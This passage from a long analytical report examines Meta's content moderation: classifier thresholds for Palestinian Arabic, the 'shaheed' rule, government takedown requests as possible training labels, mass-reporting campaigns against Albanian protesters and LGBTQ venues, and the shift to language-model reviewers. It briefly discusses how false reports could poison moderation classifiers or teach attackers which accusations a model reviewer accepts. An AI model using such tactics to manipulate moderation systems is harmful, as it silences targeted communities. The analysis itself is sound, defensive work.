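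A surge in abuse does justify lowering the threshold somewhat, because a comment with a given score is then more likely to be abusive than the score suggests. If the abusive share in this example doubled to 8 percent, and the new abuse resembled the old, a comment scoring 66 percent would be as likely to be abusive as one scoring 80 percent had been. For a comment scoring 25 percent to be that likely to be abusive, a third of all comments would have to be abusive. Meta therefore almost certainly accepted more mistakes to hide more abuse. It could reasonably argue that hiding a harmless comment, which readers can still open, does less damage than leaving incitement in view during a war.

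A lower threshold for one population is harder to justify. If the manager judged the amount of abuse by the classifier's scores, its mistakes about Palestinian Arabic would have made abuse in that population look more common than it was. Lowering the threshold would then have hidden more of the misread comments.

Muslim employees objected in an internal forum. One wrote that Meta's words and actions "seem completely opposed", because it had promised to apply its policies equally around the world. BSR's review covers only 2021, but this change looks closer to BSR's definition of intentional bias than anything the review found, since Meta deliberately treated comments from one place differently. Meta's defenders could answer that it was responding to the amount of abuse and not to anyone's nationality. BSR's definition doesn't specify whether the reason or the difference in treatment matters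 more.

### The rule on "shaheed"

Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" removed harmless posts even when moderators and classifiers applied it correctly. The usual translation is "martyr", but people also use the word for someone who died in an accident or a natural disaster, and some Muslim communities use it as a personal name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to a person on its list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. The company told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

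Meta had begun to reconsider the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a new one, and in 2023 it asked the Board for advice. In March 2024 the Board concluded that the rule restricted far too much speech. It recommended removing a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an event Meta has designated, such as the 7 October attacks. The Board said news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up even then.

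CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the change could promote violent and pro-terror content. The Board agreed that extremists sometimes use the word "shaheed" to glorify killers, but it thought Meta's other rules could deal with this if the company enforced them accurately. CyberWell argued that Meta was already failing to do so, and urged it to put more resources into enforcing its other rules against glorifying violence.

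Meta had proposed six signals of violence. It tested the Board's three on real posts and reported that they caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. It accepted the recommendation in July 2024. The result supports the Board's view, though Meta ran the test itself and gave no figures.

Even the old rule covered only people on the list. Yet Cristiano describes Meta acting against a farewell to "martyr" Sameh Aqtash, a man with no ties to a listed group who died in a settler attack in the West Bank in 2023. Meta also removed a man's tribute to his mother, who had died in Gaza. These were mistakes by Meta's own standards, but the rule may have encouraged them. A classifier trained on large numbers of "shaheed" removals could learn to treat the word itself as a violation, much as Jigsaw's classifier learned to associate "gay" with abuse.

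Changing the rule would not correct labels that moderators had already applied, so a classifier could keep applying the old rule unless Meta relabeled those posts or dropped them from the training data. Cristiano's evidence on this is encouraging but limited. His collection of user complaints contains 17 cases involving the word, none after July 2024. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven more by the end of 2025.

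### Government requests as possible training labels

Organized users can report posts to Meta, but governments have a privileged channel for doing so. *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign to Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* (Drop Site News, April 2025) describes how Israel used that channel, based on internal Meta data from whistleblowers.

According to the data, Meta had complied with 94 percent of Israel's takedown requests since 7 October 2023, removing more than 90,000 posts in an average of 30 seconds. Israel filed more requests than any other government. Only 1.3 percent of them targeted users in Israel, while more than half targeted users in Egypt, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. All the requests used the same text, whatever the posts contained. It described the 7 October attacks, cited Israeli laws on incitement and on humiliating images of victims, and added that the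 posts appeared to break Facebook's rules.

The claim about training comes from Meta whistleblowers, not from the published figures. They told Drop Site News that human reviewers almost always check government requests to remove posts, and that Meta feeds the reviewers' decisions back into its AI system. They alleged that Meta removed posts at Israel's request without human review but still used the results as training data.

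Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so a government request that reaches a reviewer can presumably produce a training label. But only the whistleblowers say that unreviewed removals also became labels. The 30-second average doesn't prove their claim, because it may be the time spent on each post, which would have been enough to read many of them. If it is the time spent on a whole request, careful review would have been impossible, since a request linked to 15 posts on average.

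A compliance rate of 94 percent also does not show that the labels were false. The rate may be high because Israel chose posts that really did praise the attacks, or because Meta approved requests carelessly. Independent reviewers could investigate by checking a random sample of the 90,000 posts. If many were harmless, their removal could have taught a classifier to treat harmless posts as violations. Even then, it would be hard to justify calling this data poisoning, because there is no evidence that Israel wanted to influence a classifier as well as get the posts removed.

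Drop Site News also estimates that Meta's expanded automatic enforcement removed, banned or suppressed another 38.8 million posts. The 90,000 posts removed at Israel's request equal only 0.2 percent of that number. The poisoning experiments showed that even a small set of examples can affect how a classifier treats rare expressions. But Meta also lowered its thresholds in this period, which alone could have produced a large increase in enforcement. The published data do not separate the effect of the lower thresholds from any effect of the 90,000 posts on the classifier.

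In its reply, Meta (2025) strongly rejected the allegations, especially those of bias among its staff. It said it does not remove posts simply because a government asks. According to Meta, it first checks the posts against its own policies and, if they break none, conducts a legal review and then a human rights review. The reply disputes the allegations about how Meta decides on requests, but it does not settle whether the resulting removals became training data.

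Israel does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 report. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) reported that Israel was using the same text about 7 October in requests concerning its war with Iran. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thought the repetition suggested that Israel did not expect a careful review. Israel's Justice Ministry did not respond to The Intercept. Israel's State Attorney's Office had earlier put Meta's compliance rate for 2023 at 92 percent, which makes the leaked figure credible.

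Meta told The Intercept that anyone can report content and that it applies the same policies whoever reports it. The company said it was "wrong and irresponsible" to imply that the requests were unusual or improper. Meta also seems to have refused at least one major request. According to a source, Israel asked Meta to restrict all images of war damage on Israeli territory, and Meta had not agreed by June 2026.

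Some requests for review come from within the company. Internal messages seen by Drop Site News show Jordana Cutler, Meta's policy director for Israel and a former adviser to Benjamin Netanyahu, telling staff to look for posts about the Palestinian novelist Ghassan Kanafani. He had been a spokesman for an organization later designated as terrorist. The Intercept (2024) reported that no one at Meta has a similar role solely representing Palestinian views. If staff search more often for one side's violations, they will find more of them, and the results will give a classifier more training examples from that side, even if every label is correct.

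### What the error figures measure

Internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen indicated that Facebook wrongly treated harmless Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time. York and McSherry (2026), who work for the digital rights group EFF, cite this figure in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* and attribute the mistakes to algorithms. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press report on the documents, attributes them to moderators.

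The figure presumably means that 77 percent of the posts Facebook classed as terrorist were harmless. It cannot mean that Facebook removed 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts, because very little Arabic content would have been left. If Facebook flagged 1,000 posts out of 100,000 and 770 of those were harmless, the false positive rate would be about 0.8 percent. That would still be a serious failure, because most of the removals would be wrong. The statistic is also more than five years old.

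Two other figures also describe posts that Facebook had already removed. The Associated Press report published by Arab News found that nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed were mistakes. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab annotators to judge 448 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 conflict. More than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Deleted posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules*. Together these figures are good evidence that mistakes were common among Arabic removals, but they do not compare Arabic with Hebrew.

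In August 2026, news articles such as The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) described a report by Cristiano and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. The report covers 3,520 complaints that users sent to 7amleh between 2021 and 2025, a third of them about suspended accounts. Only 1,144 could be linked to a specific policy, and 57 percent of those involved Meta's policy on dangerous organizations. Meta eventually reversed 926 of its decisions, including removals of news posts that quoted Hamas or the leader of Hezbollah without praising them.

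These figures don't give an error rate, because people complained when they believed Meta had wronged them, and nobody knows how many similar posts Meta left alone. Cristiano acknowledges that the collection is not a random sample and cannot show whether Meta was more likely to make mistakes about Palestinian content than about other content. Only 620 complaints included a screenshot of the content Meta had acted on.

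The same problem affects Human Rights Watch's finding, cited by Drop Site News, that 1,049 of the 1,050 cases it documented involved peaceful support for Palestine. Human Rights Watch was documenting the suppression of posts by Palestinians and their supporters, so the near absence of pro-Israel posts is weak evidence of how Meta treated such posts.

Cristiano also argues that Meta became less accurate after 7 October. Before that date, Meta admitted wrongly removing content in 14 of about 1,750 appeals from 7amleh. Afterwards, it did so in 248 of about 1,080. Meta may have made more mistakes, as one would expect with lower thresholds, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Cristiano calls the overall pattern "structural and intentional" erasure. The complaints support his concern about repeated errors but cannot show intent, because a wrong removal looks the same to the user whatever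 caused it.

### Abuse that stayed up

People can complain when Meta removes their posts, but those who post abuse that Meta misses have no removal to appeal. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of the violations it failed to remove, so BSR relied on interviews, internal material and individual cases. It found that Meta had left up hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab and Jewish Israelis, and Jews in other countries, as well as praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. Interviewees told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to plan attacks on Arabs, other Jews and journalists.

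Organizations that track antisemitism found posts in May 2021 that Meta had not removed even though they clearly broke its rules. BSR could not verify their data but concluded that moderators lacked cultural knowledge and that Meta's policy staff did not cover enough languages, including small European ones. A lower threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories would not help with antisemitic posts in those languages, and it might not catch coded abuse, which language models still miss in tests.

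Meta said it had built a Hebrew classifier after BSR's review. But in October 2023 it acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it lacked the data to make the classifier work properly, according to the Journal, as quoted by The Intercept. Without a classifier scoring Hebrew comments, changing a threshold would not affect them. 7amleh said it had received hundreds of examples of incitement in Hebrew since the start of the war. The Intercept found dozens of posts with a Hebrew hashtag that roughly means "erase Gaza".

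BSR recommended that Meta track how much of the hate speech on its platforms is antisemitic, Islamophobic, anti-Arab or homophobic. In its final update on BSR's review, Meta (2025) said it would take no further action on this recommendation, citing limited resources and other priorities. It had already declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region. But in November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect, which it expects to reduce errors.

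To find out whether it has, Meta could take random samples of both the posts it removed and the posts it left up, in Palestinian Arabic, Hebrew and other languages, and have people who know each language and its coded expressions label them. Meta could then compare how well it protects Palestinians, Israelis and Jews elsewhere from abuse with how often it silences them by mistake.

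## Mass reporting and the Instagram suspensions of 2026

A group of ordinary users can file hundreds of reports against the same person, even without a special channel to Meta like the one Israel used. In 2026, Instagram suspended the accounts of protesters in Albania and of LGBTQ venues, publications and performers on four continents, and some of the account holders blamed false reports. Some evidence suggests that people coordinated their complaints in the Albanian case. The evidence is much weaker for the LGBTQ accounts, and errors by Meta's software could explain many of those suspensions.

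### How a report leads to a removal

If a platform hid every post that received, say, 20 reports, any 20 people could get any post hidden. Large platforms deny working this way. Instagram says on its help pages that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes something, and YouTube says on its own help pages that it will not remove a video that breaks no rule, however often people report it.

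Mass reporting can work even if these statements are true, because each report can lead to a review and each review can go wrong. Suppose reviewers mistakenly remove 2 percent of the harmless posts they check. If hostile users report 100 of a bar's old posts, which might otherwise never have been looked at again, the bar has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of losing at least one. If the platform suspends accounts after three violations, the bar has about a one in three chance of losing its account.

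Reporting one post repeatedly can also work if a different reviewer judges it each time. After 50 independent reviews, a harmless post would have a 64 percent chance of removal. A platform can prevent this by grouping the reports and reviewing the post once.

Automated reviewers make more consistent mistakes. A classifier will usually give the same post the same score, so reporting the post again gains little. But if the classifier has learned to treat a phrase as a violation, it may remove every post that contains the phrase, rather than two in a hundred. An attacker who noticed such a phrase on a bar's weekly flyers could get the account suspended with a handful of reports.

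Platforms act on some legal complaints before anyone decides who is right. A platform that ignores a valid copyright claim risks liability, so it often removes the video, abusive or not, and leaves the user to dispute the claim afterward. Platforms also disable accounts that collect repeated copyright claims, so the number of copyright complaints can matter a great deal.

### Vietnam and Albania

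In a December 2021 threat report, Meta announced that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for falsely reporting activists and other government critics. The network filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others, mostly from real and duplicate accounts. The most common complaint was impersonation. Some members created fake accounts under a target's name, then reported the real account as the impostor.

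A reviewer who receives such a complaint has to decide which of two accounts is real, so even a classifier that judged every post correctly would not protect the activist. Meta's announcement is good evidence of coordination, because Meta could see who had filed the complaints, but it does not establish how many activists lost their accounts. The volume of complaints suggests that the members thought filing more of them would help, but they may have been wrong.

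The people who attacked Albanian protest accounts mainly used copyright claims. The protests began in late May 2026 against a luxury resort planned for a protected stretch of coast. A company belonging to Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, is behind the project, according to InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов’язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico. The protests grew into a wider movement, the Flamingo Revolution, and protesters called for Prime Minister Edi Rama to resign.

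Users first found that they could not use Instagram's "collab" feature, which publishes one post from two accounts, with a protest page. Within days, Instagram was removing posts and restricting accounts, according to OBCT's *Albania, voices of the "Flamingo Revolution" face online attacks and account shutdowns* (2026). On 31 August, the advocacy group Repro Uncensored announced that it had confirmed dozens of cases. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright complaints, according to its *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*. Some users received several notices within minutes, then more complaints against the new profiles they opened after a suspension.

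Users told reporters that some notices concerned material they had made or filmed themselves (Skai.gr, *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram που αντιδρούν στο τουριστικό project*, 2026). If so, those claims were false, but others may have been valid, since protest videos often contain music or television footage. Checking that each claim is true would not stop every such campaign, because someone who wants to silence a movement can file valid claims against its members and ignore everyone else who uses the same song.

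The most direct evidence of an organized attack comes from Martha Dimitratou, the founder of Repro Uncensored, who said that in at least one case, a person who had filed the reports admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. This is a secondhand account from a campaigning organization, and it does not identify who paid. Agron Shehaj, an opposition party leader who lost his account on 2 September, told Politico that governments, or people they had mobilized, could easily exploit the platform's unclear rules. He believed this was happening in Albania, but the payment alone does not connect the government to the campaign.

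The size of the campaign is also uncertain. Shehaj said hundreds of accounts were closed overnight, while Albeu.com's *Publikojnë aktivitetet e protestës, mbyllen profilet në "Instagram" të 23 personave* (2026) reported 23 closed profiles on 3 September. Some users kept their accounts but could not stream live.

Meta said it was reviewing the cases and had already restored some accounts it had removed by mistake. Those mistakes could still have resulted from an attack, because a false claim works only if the platform wrongly acts on it. Nothing indicates that the claims changed how a moderation classifier scores protest videos, so this was mass reporting and, as far as anyone knows, not data poisoning.

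### Queer venues lose their accounts

In December 2025, more than 50 organizations working on LGBTQ rights, abortion access and reproductive health accused Meta of restricting or removing accounts. On New Year's Day 2026, Marty Sokol found that Instagram had removed the page of Club Cobra, his queer venue in Los Angeles. His other venue, Club Chico, lost its page in May, and by June around a dozen staff and promoters had lost theirs too. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) describes these cases and others in Europe and Brazil.

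The owner of Catch One, which opened as Los Angeles' first nightclub for Black lesbians, estimated that ticket sales fell by as much as 80 percent while the club could not promote events on Facebook and Instagram as usual. In May, Instagram suspended at least five prominent queer accounts in Brazil that together had more than 1.7 million followers. The same month, a coalition that included the Dutch organization COC Nederland sent Meta a formal legal demand to change how it blocks accounts, and BUTT Magazine joined the action. Most of the European accounts have since returned.

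Five venues in Sydney and Melbourne had lost Instagram or Facebook accounts by July, according to DNA's *Your Favourite Gay Venues Are Vanishing From Instagram*. One of them, The Laird, permanently lost its Instagram account even though the person who runs its social media appealed seven times. The owner of another venue suspected that Meta wanted to push venues into buying advertisements, but offered no evidence beyond the suspensions.

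The Stud, a cooperatively owned queer nightclub in San Francisco, lost its Instagram account early on 25 July, the day before a street fair that brings in much of its yearly income. Its owners said people had falsely flagged old posts as human trafficking. After protests from the public and local and state politicians, Meta restored the account and its 32,000 followers at about 6:40 that evening (Pho, 2026, *After outcry, Meta reverses suspension of SoMa queer bar’s Instagram page*).

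Instagram suspended the original account of Beaux, a nightclub in the same city, in 2025, a replacement in April 2026 and another replacement on 15 September. Barmann (2026), in *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta*, reports that the newest account returned within a day, after the manager publicly asked for help from anyone with contacts at Meta or in the media. That account had just over 2,000 followers. Instagram never restored the original, which had more than 24,000. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue’s Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns*, reports that Meta also suspended the Instagram and Facebook accounts of Powerhouse, another San Francisco venue, on 27 August.

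The suspensions continued into the autumn. Instagram suspended the account of Anthem, a nightclub in Orlando, on 20 October, just after the city's Pride weekend. The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026) reports that the suspension notice referred to Meta's Community Standards but did not identify a post or a rule. Instagram also suspended Anthem's replacement account.

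| Place | Accounts | Suspended | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Club Cobra, Club Chico, staff and promoters | January to June | Returned in September, after the Los Angeles Times contacted Meta | Wells |
| Los Angeles | Catch One (Facebook) | Date unknown | Returned 10 September, after a state legislator contacted Meta | Wells |
| Brazil | At least five, including GayBlogBR | May | Several returned after Folha de S.Paulo contacted Meta | Wells |
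| Melbourne | The Laird | By 20 July | Lost for good after seven appeals | DNA |
| San Francisco | The Stud | 25 July | Returned the same day, after public protest | Pho |
| San Francisco | Beaux, third account | 15 September | Returned the next day; two earlier accounts did not | Barmann |
| Orlando | Anthem | 20 October | Still missing on 23 October | The Advocate |

Several accounts returned only after a newspaper or a politician intervened, which The Advocate reported under the headline *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages* (2026). This suggests that many of the suspensions were errors that Meta staff could quickly recognize once they looked. But a company may also restore an account to end bad publicity, and reporters tend to cover the cases that look most unfair. Outside pressure did not always work. In *Leather bars have a bone to pick with Meta’s moderation machine*,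 Jimenez Larios (2026) found that some pages of San Francisco's leather bars, kink clubs and queer nonprofits returned within a day, some returned after an outcry and some never returned.

### False reports, classifier errors or new policies

The Stud has the strongest case for having been falsely reported. Ruskin (2026), in *Stud Asks Meta For Help With Instagram Suspension*, reports that co-owner Honey Mahogany said unknown parties had started flagging the club's posts about trans parties as human trafficking. The timing and the age of the posts fit her account. A classifier that checks posts when they appear would normally have flagged them much earlier, so something must have drawn attention to them later. That could have been a batch of hostile reports or a new classifier that Meta ran over old posts.

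Meta never explained the suspension, so nobody outside the company can confirm whether anyone filed reports, or how many. Ruskin notes that a caller had delivered an anti-trans rant at a meeting of the city's Board of Supervisors a few days earlier. The call shows hostility in the city, but it does not connect the caller to Instagram.

False reports alone would not explain the suspensions, because a reviewer or a classifier still had to accept them. A flyer for a club night may show a lightly dressed performer, a price, a time and an address, much like an advertisement for commercial sex, so a classifier trained to find trafficking could plausibly confuse the two. Rachel Ryan, the club's general manager, said both that the algorithm needed "a little tweak" and that Meta's system empowered right-wing users to harass LGBTQ people.

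Other venues' experiences point more towards a classifier. UBQ in Melbourne had all its weekly event posts flagged, and their only obvious common feature was the phrase "Be here, be Queer". Human reviewers who made occasional mistakes would probably have let some through. Earlier tests of commercial services found that words such as "gay" raised a message's score even in harmless sentences, so such an error would not be surprising. UBQ could learn more by posting the same flyer with and without the phrase, although a hostile follower might report both.

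Beaux's last posts before its September suspension were mainly flyers and photographs of shirtless men and of men dancing together. Barmann suspects that Meta's systems treat mildly sexual party pictures as violations of a ban on promoting sexual activity. Establishing bias would require comparing how Instagram treats these pictures and similar ones from straight nightclubs. If Instagram removed both, the rule or the classifier would be too strict about sexual content in general but not specifically biased against gay venues.

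A cluster of suspensions may have a simpler cause than a coordinated attack. Two Sydney venues, Palms on Oxford and Tribe @ 231, lost their accounts within an hour of each other on a Wednesday night. The day before, they had linked their profiles and announced that they were entirely gay-owned. A hostile reader could have reported both. But because the venues share a chief executive and had linked their profiles, the suspension of one could also have triggered the suspension of the other. Links between accounts might also explain why Club Cobra's staff lost their pages along with the club.

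Replacement accounts raise a similar problem, because platforms often forbid suspended users from opening them. Software that recognized the owner of Beaux's second or third account could have suspended it under this rule, without any new report and regardless of what the club posted. One false accusation in 2025 could therefore have led to several later suspensions that look like separate attacks.

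In other cases, the attacker may have taken over the account. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. If the hackers posted the material, a classifier could have judged it correctly while Meta punished the wrong person. In that case, better account security would have helped Rodney more than a better classifier.

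The venues have not identified a new Meta rule that would explain the suspensions, although some people blame the company's policy changes since Donald Trump returned to office. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, has pointed out that Meta now allows users to call queer and trans people "mentally ill". This change leaves more abuse online, but it does not forbid a club from advertising a party. The quick restorations also count against a new rule, since Meta would have had no obvious reason, other than avoiding bad publicity, to restore an account that broke a rule it had just introduced.

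Meta could still have enforced an old rule more strictly. It lowered its thresholds for acting on comments from the Palestinian territories without changing the rules those comments had supposedly broken, and it could have done the same for sexual content. The venues would then have noticed what seemed to be a new policy, even though the written rules had not changed. There is no direct evidence that Meta did this, and only Meta could provide it.

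Complaints about unequal removals predate these changes. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (2021), a survey study by Haimson and colleagues, found that all three groups reported more removals than other participants, but for different kinds of content. Conservatives often lost posts that were offensive or contained misinformation, which the platforms' rules forbade. Transgender participants described losing posts about trans or queer issues, as well as posts that were removed as "adult" despite following the rules. Black participants often lost posts about racism and racial justice.

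The survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report, so it cannot give error rates. But it weakens any explanation that depends entirely on the events of 2025 and 2026. The number of removals alone does not prove unfair treatment, here or in BSR's comparison of Arabic and Hebrew.

The news reports cited here name 15 suspended venues in the United States and Australia, but nobody has published the suspension rate for comparable bars. If Instagram had 3,000 LGBTQ venues worldwide and wrongly suspended one business in 200 each year, it would suspend about 15 of them without any bias. Four of the 15 are in San Francisco, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though reporters there were also looking for cases. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, which indicates that many other users believe they were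 treated the same way.

Meta could settle much of this from its records, which should show whether a report, a classifier or a link to another account came first in each suspension, and whether the same people had reported several venues. It could then compare these venues with other nightclubs of similar size. On the public evidence, classifier error is the most plausible explanation for the repeated flags at UBQ, and false reports are a serious possibility at The Stud. For most of the other venues, the evidence does not favor any one cause.

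### The suspension of No Kings

Meta did explain one prominent suspension, and its explanation involved no user reports. The No Kings Coalition's main Instagram account disappeared on 17 October 2026, while the group was holding protests against President Trump across the United States (DeFrank, 2026, *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*). The account went offline at around 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and returned about 90 minutes later, but the group could not post again until after 5 p.m., according to Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*.

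Meta spokesperson Andy Stone apologized that evening and called the suspension an error. He said posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone later said instead that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. In *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*, Torff (2026) quotes him as saying the requests resembled "automated bot traffic".

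The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) describes the tool as working at roughly four times the speed of normal human browsing. But Stone, as quoted by Legum, referred to an increase on the day of the protest, which does not necessarily mean that the tool was four times as fast as a person. The newspaper's headline is wrong, because Meta admitted the suspension.

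The second explanation fits the group's reply better, since a tool can read thousands of posts while the account publishes almost nothing. But Stone did not make clear who was running the tool. If someone at No Kings was using it through the group's account, Meta's software misjudged a legitimate user. If an outsider could trigger the suspension by reading the group's posts too quickly, attackers could get an account suspended without reporting it.

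Legum lists the case among several errors that affected critics of Trump, including the Albanian protesters and President Lula of Brazil. He asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings, and Meta did not answer that question. He had reason to ask, because in October 2025 Meta had closed a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents at the Justice Department's request. But Meta's failure to answer is not evidence of a similar request here. Legum also chose his examples because they involved Trump's critics, and a list of wrongly suspended conservatives might look equally convincing.

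The case does suggest another possible explanation for some of the venues' suspensions. A club's staff and promoters may log in, post and browse far more than usual before a big event, and bot-detection software could have reacted to that activity even if a content classifier would have left every post alone. The Stud lost its account the day before a street fair, and Anthem lost its own just after Pride. However, the Stud's owners reported an accusation of trafficking, which would not fit this explanation unless several systems were involved.

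### Language models as reviewers

While these accounts were disappearing, Meta was replacing many of its human reviewers with large language models. In June 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the plans, reported that the models had taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to people. Meta expected to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) gives the end of the year as the deadline.

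Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios for the statement that AI already did 50 percent of content review. This figure probably refers to the difficult cases that classifiers used to pass to a person, not to all moderation decisions, since software was already making nearly all of those. The headline applies the 90 percent figure to staff, but the reported plan concerned review work, and only for certain types of content. Meta also announced 8,000 job losses in May, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

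Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. These employees are well placed to notice such problems, though they have reason to resent the cuts.

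Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer enforcement mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more real violations. It also denied enforcing its rules according to people's politics or advocacy. When the New York Times asked about five wrongly banned accounts, a spokesperson said that older tools had banned all of them. If so, those five cases are not evidence against the new models. Meta has not said which tools suspended most of the queer venues.

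An improvement of 13 percent is plausible, since language models handle context much better than keyword filters do. But the average can improve while one group's treatment gets worse. The table shows an invented example in which human reviewers and a language model check the same posts, with the number of harmless posts each removes.

| Posts by | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
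| LGBTQ venues | 5 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

The model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall but three times as many about LGBTQ venues. If Meta used some of the billions of dollars it expects to save each year to check twice as many posts, it would make 74 percent more mistakes in total, even with a 13 percent lower error rate.

Language models could also make mass reporting less effective in some ways. They cost little enough to run that they could examine an account's whole history before deciding on a report, and fatigue does not affect their decisions. Meta could use them to detect, for example, that 300 reports came from accounts that had never followed the target, and give those reports less weight, as some of the systems for estimating users' reliability would. But a model that misinterprets a community's language would consistently approve false reports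 about it, and attackers could learn which accusations the model tends to accept.

Appeals are a safeguard only if the second review can reach a different result. According to the Chinese summary, human reviewers usually handle appeals, but Constantin describes one that was apparently refused automatically. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed in March after Meta accused her of fraud. A week later she received a refusal that read, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

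The Laird's seven appeals suggest the same weakness. If each appeal had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a mistake, a wrongly suspended venue would lose all seven less than 1 percent of the time. Either Meta thought The Laird really had broken a rule, or the later reviews largely repeated the first. Human reviewers could repeat an earlier verdict as easily as a model could if that verdict was all they saw.

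Meta could reduce this risk by assigning the appeal to someone who knows the community and has not seen the first decision. The notice should also identify the post, the rule and whether the case began with a report, a classifier or a copyright claim. Anthem's owner received none of this information, so he could not explain why the club's flyers were harmless or show that someone had lied about them. EU law already requires platforms to give users some of it.

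## Legal rules on false reports in the EU and the United States

If Anthem had been a nightclub in Brussels, Instagram would have had to give its owner specific reasons for suspending the account. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives rights to both the person who reports a post and the person who wrote it. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers only intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, and its rules for platforms give rights only to the person who asks for removal.

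| | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for acting on a notice | No fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| Penalty for false notices | Platforms must stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones | None |
| Ways to restore wrongly removed content | Appeal to the platform, an outside dispute body or a court | None required |
| Correction of training data after a reversal | Not required | Not required |

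### A false notice in the EU

Suppose a queer bar in Brussels posts a party flyer, and a hostile user reports it to the platform as an advertisement for human trafficking.

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act lets anyone send a notice about content they consider illegal. The platform's form must ask for an explanation, the exact location of the content, the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender honestly believes the notice is accurate and complete. The article does not require the platform to check the name. People who report child sexual abuse don't have to give their name. This exception protects honest witnesses, but it also lets people make one of the most damaging false accusations anonymously.

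If a notice makes it obvious, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal, the platform counts as knowing about it and can become liable for leaving it up. A notice about a party flyer should not meet that test, but a cautious platform might remove the flyer anyway.

If the platform removes the flyer, Article 17 requires it to send the bar a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must identify the law or rule the flyer allegedly broke and explain why. It must also disclose any use of software to find the flyer or decide the case and, where relevant, whether the decision followed a notice. Meta never confirmed these details to The Stud. The platform names the sender of a notice only where strictly necessary, so the bar will probably not learn who lied about it. The same duty applies when a platform makes a post less visible, so Instagram would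 seem to need to send a statement for each comment it hides in the EU without telling the author.

Under Article 20, the bar has at least six months to appeal to the platform, free of charge. If the appeal gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the flyer is legal and follows the platform's terms, the platform must restore it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not rely on software alone. But a person who approves hundreds of software recommendations an hour might count as supervising them. The article also doesn't require a reviewer who has not seen the first decision. If the platform had left the flyer up, the hostile user could have appealed too.

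If the appeal fails, Article 21 lets the bar take the case to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The service costs users little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the bar wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform, but the bar can still go to court. A decision after 90 days would come far too late to help with a party flyer, but the bar would still benefit from recovering a suspended account.

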